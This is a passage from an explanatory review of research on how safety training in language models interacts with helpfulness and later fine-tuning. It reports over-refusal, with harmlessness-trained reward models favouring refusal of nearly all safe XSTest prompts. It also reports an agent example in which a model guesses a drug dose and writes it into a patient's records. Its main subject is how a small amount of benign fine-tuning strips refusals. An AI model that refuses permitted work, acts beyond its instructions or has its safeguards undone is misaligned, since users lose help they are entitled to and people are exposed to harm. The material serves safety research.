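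Retention makes the interference look larger than it is, because the single-objective models often had opposite biases. If one model always favours refusal and another always favours compliance, one of them is right on every item. The results on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, come close to this:

| Training data | Unsafe prompts: refusal scored higher | Safe prompts: answer scored higher |
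|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

On average across the two columns, the mixed models were right 75% of the time and the single-objective models only 51 to 52%. Learning both objectives allowed a reward model to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones.

Average accuracy shows more clearly how much joint training lost. On the helpfulness tasks, the mixed models scored about 50%, against 51% for models trained on helpfulness alone. On the harmlessness tasks, they scored about 61%, against 71% for models trained on harmlessness alone. Most of that loss came from dangerous requests. On one set of these, the mixed models favoured the refusal 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the harmlessness-only models. Joint training therefore reduced safety somewhat, but the harmlessness-only models also favour refusing nearly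 every safe request in XSTest.

The helpfulness-only models learned from conversations in which people mostly asked for ordinary help, yet on the same dangerous requests they favoured the refusal only 0.2% of the time. They had generalised from being helpful to complying with almost anything. Helpfulness and harmlessness could conflict in this way even when the training data contain no harmful requests. However, these models had no earlier safety training to lose, so the result does not show that ordinary instructions would overwrite such training.

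### Opposition inside the reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova next looked for the neurons behind each objective. They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data and set these activations to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. The researchers infer that neurons serving one objective often suppress the other.

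The numbers also fit a simpler explanation. Removing these neurons may have weakened whatever bias a model had. In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy on XSTest fell by 27 points for unsafe prompts and rose by 27 points for safe ones. Both changes moved extreme results towards the middle, as random scoring would.

The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Silencing the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Silencing the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. At about 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which isn't enough to explain the whole difference in accuracy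 loss.

The shared neurons might hold information that both objectives use in the same way, or they might push performance in opposite directions. To find out, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model, a technique called activation patching. They scored the result +1 if the two patches changed performance in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with +0.09.

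Clear opposition therefore appeared only on the harmlessness tasks, where the two single-objective models already made opposite choices. It may be weaker in large models, since Bai and colleagues found a smaller trade-off in larger models and the base models here are small. All the harmlessness comparisons came from HH-RLHF, and a different definition of harmlessness might not produce the same conflict in these neurons.

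### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried changing the definition of harmlessness. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe safety training that judges the model's answer, rather than teaching the model to judge the user's request as refusal training had done. They illustrate the problem with judging requests using a question about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same information was requested more bluntly.

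The new training starts with supervised examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well or offering a safe alternative.

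Multiplying the helpfulness score (h) by the safety score (s) gives a reward of 0 to both a fully helpful but unsafe answer (h = 1, s = 0) and a safe but useless refusal (h = 0, s = 1). An equally weighted sum would give each of them 0.5. Under the product, a safe alternative with h = 0.5 and s = 1 gets 0.5, so training encourages the model to offer one.

OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The old policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not usable instructions.

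Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in their safety training, one of which was trained to give safe completions. That model's answers were safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Among the safe answers to malicious prompts, its helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

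The automated helpfulness scores partly reflect what the new model was trained to do, because the grader gave a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with good alternatives a higher one, much as the training reward did. Human reviewers are a better check, because they judged safety without seeing OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

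GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, beat o3 by wider margins. Its safety was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones, and its answers were also more helpful. But the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the controlled pair is stronger evidence about safe-completion training.

Later work has still aimed to make safe answers more useful, sometimes without changing what the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives while preserving its refusal decisions.

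Safe completions remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness only for requests that have a safe and useful answer. Someone who wants working instructions for a weapon will not be satisfied by a polite explanation, even if it scores well for indirect helpfulness. OpenAI's policy also requires the model to refuse anyone who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information is general enough to give to another user.

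## How much safety is lost when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data

In their 2023 experiments on harmless data, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. Each model went through the data once, and the Llama runs followed the officially recommended settings. The share of harmful requests whose answers got the worst score rose every time:

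| Model | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each data set had its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Qi and colleagues kept each data set's prompt the same before and after fine-tuning, so the prompts do not explain the increases.

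Safety consistently fell more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others, perhaps because the original safety data covered some categories better. More passes through Alpaca did not always make the models more harmful. Qi and colleagues think this is because overfitting also made the models worse at answering harmful requests. If they are right, a model can look safer because it has been damaged more.

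### Losses after 100 examples

Guo and colleagues found much larger losses with far less data. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. Five passes in batches of 20 come to only 25 updates. They tested each model as released and in two versions with extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. For the larger set, they paired harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on HEx-PHI, a benchmark from Qi and colleagues, averaged over two random seeds:

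| Model | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples added | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 added | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen, 256 added | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, 10,000 added | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The extra safety training lowered the ASR to zero but did little to preserve refusals during later fine-tuning. Models trained on 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than the released models in all four comparisons. Ten thousand examples clearly helped Llama on Alpaca, but made little difference on Dolly and did not help Qwen on Alpaca. Guo and colleagues got a similar result when they used DPO for the safety training. A Llama model's ASR rose from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

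Most of the safety loss had already occurred after 100 Alpaca examples. With 5,000 examples, the released Llama model ended at 71.2%, slightly below its rate after 100, and the DPO model ended at 67.9%.

### Comparing refusals with knowledge

Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is much more fragile than other abilities. They trained separate copies of the models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and MUSE-News, which tests knowledge of news articles, then fine-tuned these copies on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy on SciQ fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and its score on MUSE-News fell from 46.2 to 39.8. Qwen fell from 96.1% to 91.4% on SciQ and from 39.4 to 37.9 on MUSE-News. These drops are small compared with the rises of about 60 points or more in the ASR.

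However, the training damaged much more than Llama's ability to refuse. The released model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about 31% of its advantage over guessing after 100 examples and 93% after 5,000.

The same internal change can also move a refusal rate and a knowledge score by different amounts. Suppose a model always gives its most likely answer, and on every harmful request its preference for refusing over complying is 2 units. If fine-tuning shifts that preference by 3 units toward complying, the attack success rate jumps from 0% to 100%. Now suppose that on exam questions, the model's preference for the right answer over the closest rival is spread evenly from −3 to 7 units, so it scores 70%. The same 3-unit shift away from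 the right answers lowers the score to 40%, a drop of 30 points rather than 100.

Qwen provides better evidence that safety is especially fragile, because it lost many of its refusals but little of its knowledge. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the released model's MMLU score fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, barely changed, but its ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Llama showed a similar pattern with LoRA, losing about 3 points on MMLU after 5,000 examples while its ASR reached 44.8%.

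But refusal might not be more fragile than other behaviours that models learn late in training. The released models already scored above 92% on SciQ, so extra SciQ training had little room to improve them. Qwen's result on MUSE-News is a fairer comparison, because the extra training raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then removed about a fifth of that gain, whereas it removed all the benefit of Qwen's extra safety training. However, MUSE-News tests recall of facts, while refusal is a choice between two kinds of response. A closer comparison would use another choice between two kinds of response, trained with a similar amount of data.

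### Newer and larger models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train each one on 1,600 examples from each of five data sets, with three random seeds. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests) contain general instructions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The table gives the percentage of 288 harmful requests that each model complied with, averaged over the seeds:

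| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 47 | 45 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 66 | 50 | 83 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 23 | 38 | 9 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 19 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

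All three instruction data sets made every model less safe on average. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, as in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. On the same three data sets, it left Llama between 54% and 84% and Qwen3-8B between 41% and 71%.

Larger models may be somewhat more robust. Across the instruction data sets, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 27%, 19% and 17%. However, their original training differed. Qwen3-32B went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the two smaller models learned from larger Qwen3 models. All three also used the same LoRA settings, which may suit one size better than another. Results differed more between model families than between sizes. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size and both complied with very few harmful requests at first, but Llama lost far more safety.

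Cao and colleagues also tested some of the models partway through training. In the runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples, 18 after 400, and 22 by the end. This agrees with the early damage that Guo and colleagues found.

A version of Llama that reasons before answering almost stopped reasoning after fine-tuning on the instruction data sets, so comparing its final answers before and after would not separate the loss of reasoning from any loss of safety. The results are therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models. Cao and colleagues also did not test models above 32 billion parameters.

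### What the fine-tuning data contain

In the Cao experiments, fine-tuning on mathematics and medical questions left refusals mostly intact. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had found much the same in *Do as I do (Safely)*, where they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven data sets with definite right answers, including true-or-false questions, multiple-choice questions, sentence completion and GSM8K. They concluded that training on such data in the usual format is unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Instruction data, by contrast, are open-ended and have no single correct answer. They may also teach a more general habit of doing whatever the user asks, though neither group tested that explanation directly.

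The pattern has exceptions, most of them involving GSM8K. Fine-tuning on GSM8K made OLMo-2-13B comply with 24 to 36% of harmful requests, depending on the seed, while the same model complied with 0.3% after fine-tuning on MedQA. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K with LoRA substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cao and colleagues saw no such loss in the same Llama model, so the effect of a data set must also depend on the training settings or the test. Fraser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues in which training on GSM8K compromised the safety of a Llama-2 chat model.

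In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) compared tasks that companies often fine-tune models for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples of summarisation, code, translation or classification. They then tested the models with about 50 harmful requests for each of four tasks: writing text, writing code, translating and classifying.

Training on code usually reduced safety the most. It raised Llama's attack success rate (ASR) from 39.2% to 90.2% on harmful coding requests and from 29.4% to 100% on harmful translation requests. GPT-4o-mini's ASR on harmful coding requests rose from 12% to 48%. Training on translation, however, lowered the ASR on harmful coding requests for all three models.

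Fine-tuning hardly changed how often models complied with requests for harmful text. No model complied with more than 4% of them after any kind of training, so a test limited to such requests would have shown almost no loss of safety. But GPT-4o-mini already complied with 91.8% of harmful translation requests before fine-tuning, which left few refusals to lose. With 50 requests, each answer counts for 2 percentage points, so small changes in these results mean little.

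### New answers and familiar ones

How much safety a model loses depends on the answers in the data as well as the task. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, though the questions and training method were the same. After one pass through its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer than at the start. The researchers conclude that the damage comes mainly from new content or a new format, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

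This fits the way the training loss works. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so learning them requires little change to its weights. On this view, the data set's effect on safety depends partly on how much it changes the model. It is unclear how much safety training this model had to lose, because Fraser and colleagues describe it as instruction-tuned but link to the base version.

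### Similarity between safety data and later data

The original safety data may also affect how much safety is lost. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, did their own safety training so that they could vary the data. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus a set of safety examples, which paired harmful prompts with responses from Meta's chat model.

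They measured the cosine similarity between a model's internal representations of each safety example and each example from the later task. They built safety sets of 1,000 or 5,000 examples by choosing the most similar, the least similar or a random selection. The later harmless tasks were Alpaca and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries.

In all eight comparisons, models whose safety data was least similar to the later fine-tuning task ended up safer than those whose safety data was most similar. The gap averaged about 6 percentage points and was largest, at 10.33 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on SAMSum. That model gave unsafe answers 80.33% of the time with the most similar safety data and 70.00% with the least similar. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on examples close to the later task produces narrow refusals that are easier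 to lose.

The effect is less clear than the largest gap, 10 points, suggests. Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter models with 5,000 safety examples already differed by about 6 points, averaged over the tasks in the study, so only about 4 of the 10 points may have arisen during fine-tuning. If similarity were the main cause, random safety data should have given results between those of the other two datasets. It did on SAMSum, but it gave the worst result in three of the four comparisons on Alpaca.

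The amount of safety data mattered more. With all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples, the smaller model gave unsafe answers to 32.3% of requests after training on Alpaca. With 1,000 examples, it did so for 45 to 56%, depending on which ones were selected. Guo and colleagues found little benefit from adding 10,000 safety examples, perhaps because their released models had already had safety training, whereas Hsiung and colleagues started with base models that had none.

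### How stable the measurements are

Repeating a fine-tuning run with a different random seed can substantially change how often the model complies with harmful requests. Cao and colleagues found that compliance rates across three seeds for the same model and data differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. After training on Code-Alpaca, for example, Qwen3-14B complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

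The same model can give different results on repeated tests because language models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Fraser and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.7, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user on one attempt and wrote xenophobic abuse on another. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, but temperature made no clear difference for Mistral models.

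How much safety a model appears to lose can depend on the benchmark. The released Llama model that Guo and colleagues tested had an ASR of 6.2% on HEx-PHI but 55.2% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the version with 10,000 added safety examples had an ASR of 59.6% on HEx-PHI and 53.0% on StrongREJECT. It was then far less safe than the released model on HEx-PHI but about as safe on StrongREJECT, where fine-tuning had only undone the benefit of the extra safety training.

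Attack success rate doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues automatically scored the toxicity of answers that fulfilled requests for hate speech. Fine-tuning on Dolly made Mistral's answers more toxic on average. The Llama model fulfilled more harmful requests after the same training, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed little.

When a company fine-tunes models for its customers, the company's safeguards can affect the result. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service and found that it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during training or when the model answers. Jan and colleagues had earlier found large safety losses in the same model after training it on code, but outsiders cannot tell whether the data, the tests or a change in OpenAI's safeguards explains the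 difference.

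## What survives when preference training or reinforcement learning comes second

Supervised fine-tuning on harmless instructions often weakens refusals, but developers also adapt models with DPO and reinforcement learning. If later training overwrites earlier training, those methods should weaken refusals just as much, and the last objective should determine how the model behaves. Experiments that train a model on two objectives in both orders can test this.

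### Two rounds of DPO

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, researchers used DPO with LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then on another. They did this for four pairs of objectives, in both orders. After each round they measured the model's preference between fixed pairs of answers, using the reward margin β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) from the DPO loss. Here r compares the trained model with the original Llama model. The margin is positive if training has strengthened the model's preference for the chosen answer and negative if training has weakened it. These are the average margins for HH-RLHF:

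| Training | Harmlessness margin | Helpfulness margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 0.925 | −0.508 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.707 | 0.283 |
| Helpfulness only | −0.362 | 0.731 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.609 | 0.228 |

Helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by 23.6%. In the reverse order, harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%.

The order of helpfulness and harmlessness training hardly affected the final results. Both sequences ended with a harmlessness margin of 0.6 to 0.7 and a helpfulness margin of 0.2 to 0.3, with harmlessness slightly higher when it was trained first. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether or not the model had just been through helpfulness training. The effects of the two rounds were therefore roughly additive, whereas overwriting should have caused a larger drop after helpfulness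 training. However, each order was run only once.

The helpfulness and harmlessness objectives conflicted on HH-RLHF. Training on either one alone pushed the other's margin below zero, even though the helpfulness and harmlessness data share fewer than 1% of their prompts and the gradients were nearly perpendicular.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, helpfulness training after harmlessness training raised the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9. In the reverse order, harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on a minority of pairs can raise the average while the share falls, so the researchers treat the falling share as better evidence that the model lost some helpfulness. They think harmlessness lasted because its training signal was stronger, with a margin after one round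 15 times as large as on HH-RLHF.

Training on one objective sometimes improved another. On UltraFeedback, honesty training raised the margin for instruction-following from 8.2 to 15.1. But on HelpSteer2, the margin for verbosity fell by 6.7% after coherence training, and the margin for coherence fell by 22.2% after verbosity training.

Some individual pairs also changed in the opposite direction from the average. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the model's length-adjusted preference for the more helpful answer grew in 39.3% of pairs, and it fell most in the pairs where it had been strongest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training strengthened the preference for the more harmless answer in 71.8% of pairs, and the strongest preferences grew the most.

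All these margins come from scoring existing answers, so they do not measure what the model would write. A model can prefer the less harmful of two answers and still comply with a harmful request. This matters especially for PKU-SafeRLHF, where *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that 82.2% of the answers labelled as safer were unsafe, so the rise to 16.9 is not evidence of more refusals.

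### Agents trained on safety and then helpfulness

Plaut (2026) tested behaviour directly in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model acts as an agent with tools. A second model simulates the tools' responses, and a third scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Most of the requests are legitimate, and the danger is in how the agent carries them out. One user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but does not give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose, entered it in the patient's records, and scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

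Plaut expected released models to start out safe and become less so after helpfulness training. But all four models in the experiment, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, scored poorly on safety from the start, so Plaut gave them safety training first. The DPO pairs came from 3,888 attempts at the tasks by 27 models. Each pair was two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, with a different model as judge, and repeated this with three random splits.

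To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut defined persistence as

Persist(safety) = [Safety(S,H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)],

where S is a model trained only on safety, H is one trained only on helpfulness, and S,H is one trained on safety and then helpfulness. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did not reduce safety. A value of 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety training. Helpfulness persistence is the same measure with the roles reversed.

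Safety persistence averaged 84% at both values of β that Plaut tried, and ranged from 64% to 105% across models. Helpfulness persistence averaged 11% and 4%, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Safety training therefore dominated in both orders. DPO penalises a model for moving away from its reference model. Plaut argues that this penalty does not explain the persistence, because it also applied during safety training, which changed the models much more.

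The same calculation on the HH-RLHF margins gives a persistence of 83% for harmlessness and 59% for helpfulness. Harmlessness again persisted more, though the gap was smaller.

Across all the trained models, larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). A model trained on the average of the two scores fell near the same line. Yet an agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach before acting typically scores 3 on both measures, and GPT-5.1, which produced some of the attempts in the training data, averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. The two scores were also almost uncorrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01), so the scoring did not force a trade-off. However, far fewer pairs were available for training on both scores, and it is unclear whether such small models could have learned GPT-5.1's approach.

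Plaut tested only DPO with LoRA, on one benchmark and with models well behind the state of the art, and does not explain the mechanism. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but has not ruled it out. The starting models already scored about 2.2 to 2.7 for helpfulness, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 for safety, so safety training had more room to change them. Plaut also stresses that acting carefully on legitimate requests differs from refusing harmful ones, and does not present the result as contradicting earlier findings on chat models.

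### Supervised training in both orders

In supervised training, safety can degrade more than capability. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama-2 7B base model on a safety task and then a capability task, or the reverse. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen), avoiding social stereotypes when answering questions (BBQ) and responding gracefully to criticism of an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). The capability tasks were science questions (ARC) and two sets of common-sense questions.

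In each cell below, the first number is how many percentage points the safety task lost when it was trained first, and the second is the capability task's loss when that was trained first. Negative numbers are gains.

| Safety task | ARC | CommonsenseQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.9 / 0.1 | 4.0 / −0.1 | 38.1 / 9.3 |
| BBQ | 43.5 / 1.0 | 46.9 / 16.9 | 13.5 / 7.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 3.2 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 4.4 / −1.0 |

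The safety task lost more in all nine comparisons, with an average loss of 18 points versus 4. Some of this gap reflects how far each task's score could fall. The model scored about 61% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 after training on it, and guessing between yes and no would give about 50%, so a loss of 9.3 points removed most of what it had learned.

The biggest safety losses occurred where the two tasks had similar answer formats. Performance on BBQ fell most after training on ARC and CommonsenseQA, which also ask for a lettered choice, and performance on ToxiGen fell most after CommonsenseQA 2.0, which also has two possible answers. The model may have carried over answering patterns from the later task. About half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous: they lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is an option such as "can't answer". ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have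 an answer. Accuracy on BBQ fell from about 98% to between 51% and 55%, roughly what a model would score if it stopped choosing "can't answer" but still got the other half right. Ung and colleagues found that the model generally performed much worse on the ambiguous questions. This is the closest result in the study to a loss of refusals, because the model answers questions it should decline.

The losses were also uneven across social groups. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the loss for one group minus the average loss on the task. It was largest, at 10.1 points, when training on CommonsenseQA 2.0 followed training on ToxiGen. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims after each of the three capability tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were also among the worst affected.

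Ung and colleagues suggest that curvature explains why models forgot more of the safety tasks. The loss rose more steeply around the minimum after training on BBQ or ToxiGen than after training on the capability tasks, so a later weight change of the same size would increase it more. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting, although the comparison covers only a few tasks. Higher learning rates on the second task also caused more forgetting.

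Retraining on a random 5% of the safety data (about 110 examples for BBQ and ToxiGen) nearly restored the original performance. But the retraining was as long as the original safety training, at 100 steps.

These results differ from Plaut's in the training method, the tasks, the starting models and the definition of safety, so they cannot show that DPO protects safety better than supervised training does. Testing this requires an experiment that changes the method and keeps the task the same.

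### Why reinforcement learning may interfere less

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, made such a comparison for mathematics, science, logic and code. They trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the four tasks together or one after another:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
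| Supervised, together | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised, in sequence | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, together | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, in sequence | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

Supervised training on four tasks in sequence lowered accuracy by an average of 23.1% relative to the starting model, mostly because accuracy on the logic task fell sharply. The same method improved performance on all four when the researchers mixed the data. The tasks were therefore compatible, and the harm came from training on them one after another.

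Reinforcement learning changed the weights much less than supervised training did. The average length of the change was about 0.03, compared with 7.4, and only about 20% of the weights moved by more than 0.00001, compared with 93%. The second-order part of the harm to an earlier task grows with the square of the distance moved, so with equal curvature it would be about 60,000 times smaller under reinforcement learning. Small updates alone could therefore explain much of the difference.

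The updates for different tasks were also almost perpendicular under reinforcement learning, with cosine similarities of around 0.00001. In supervised training, the similarities ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1 in absolute value. Many of these were positive, so the tasks moved the weights in similar directions, although Zhu and colleagues call the harm from supervised training "conflict". Only some pairs, such as mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions. Most of the interference therefore does not look like one task reversing another. Supervised training may have repeatedly pushed the model towards something the data sets had in common, such as the style of their answers, at the expense of its earlier skills.

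Zhu and colleagues' second experiment supports the idea that updates from reinforcement learning are more independent of each other than updates from supervised training. They trained a separate model on each task and added all the weight changes to the starting model. The combined model kept about 94% of the separate models' performance with reinforcement learning, but only 65% with supervised training.

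### Relative rewards and the model's own answers

To explain these differences, Zhu and colleagues point to two features of group relative policy optimisation. It trains on answers that the current model has just written, known as on-policy data, and it weights each answer by its advantage, which is how much better it scored than the rest of its group. For G answers to the same question, the gradient is

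g = (1/G) Σ A_k s_k, where A_k = (r_k − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Here r_k is the reward for answer k and s_k is the gradient of its log-probability. The advantages add up to zero, so any part shared by all the s_k cancels out. Suppose that, for one weight, four answers have gradients of 10.1, 10.1, 9.9 and 9.9, and only the first two are correct. Their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the average of the gradients multiplied by their advantages is 0.1. Supervised training on the first answer would have a gradient of 10.1.

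Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the interference between two tasks, measured as the average inner product of their gradients. In supervised training, the limit depends on the full magnitude of the gradients, but in reinforcement learning it depends only on how much the gradients vary within a group of answers. That variation should be small because the same model wrote all the answers to the same question.

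They also argue that what remains after the cancellation is nearly perpendicular between tasks, because independent random vectors with many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. But a model learns only if its updates have some consistent direction, and two tasks can share that direction. For example, if a reward favours attempting an answer over declining, the advantages will push the model away from declining. Cancelling what the answers have in common does not remove this difference between them.

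Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but their experiments credit the on-policy data and not the advantages. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following, general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), then measured the average loss on other tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points:

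| Trained on | Supervised: gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / loss elsewhere | Group relative policy optimisation: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE, an older algorithm, trains on the model's own answers without comparing their rewards within a group, so the cancellation does not occur. It still caused little forgetting. Its smaller gains on some tasks might partly explain this, but on MMLU it gained nearly as much as supervised training and lost nothing on other tasks. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model also made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction-following.

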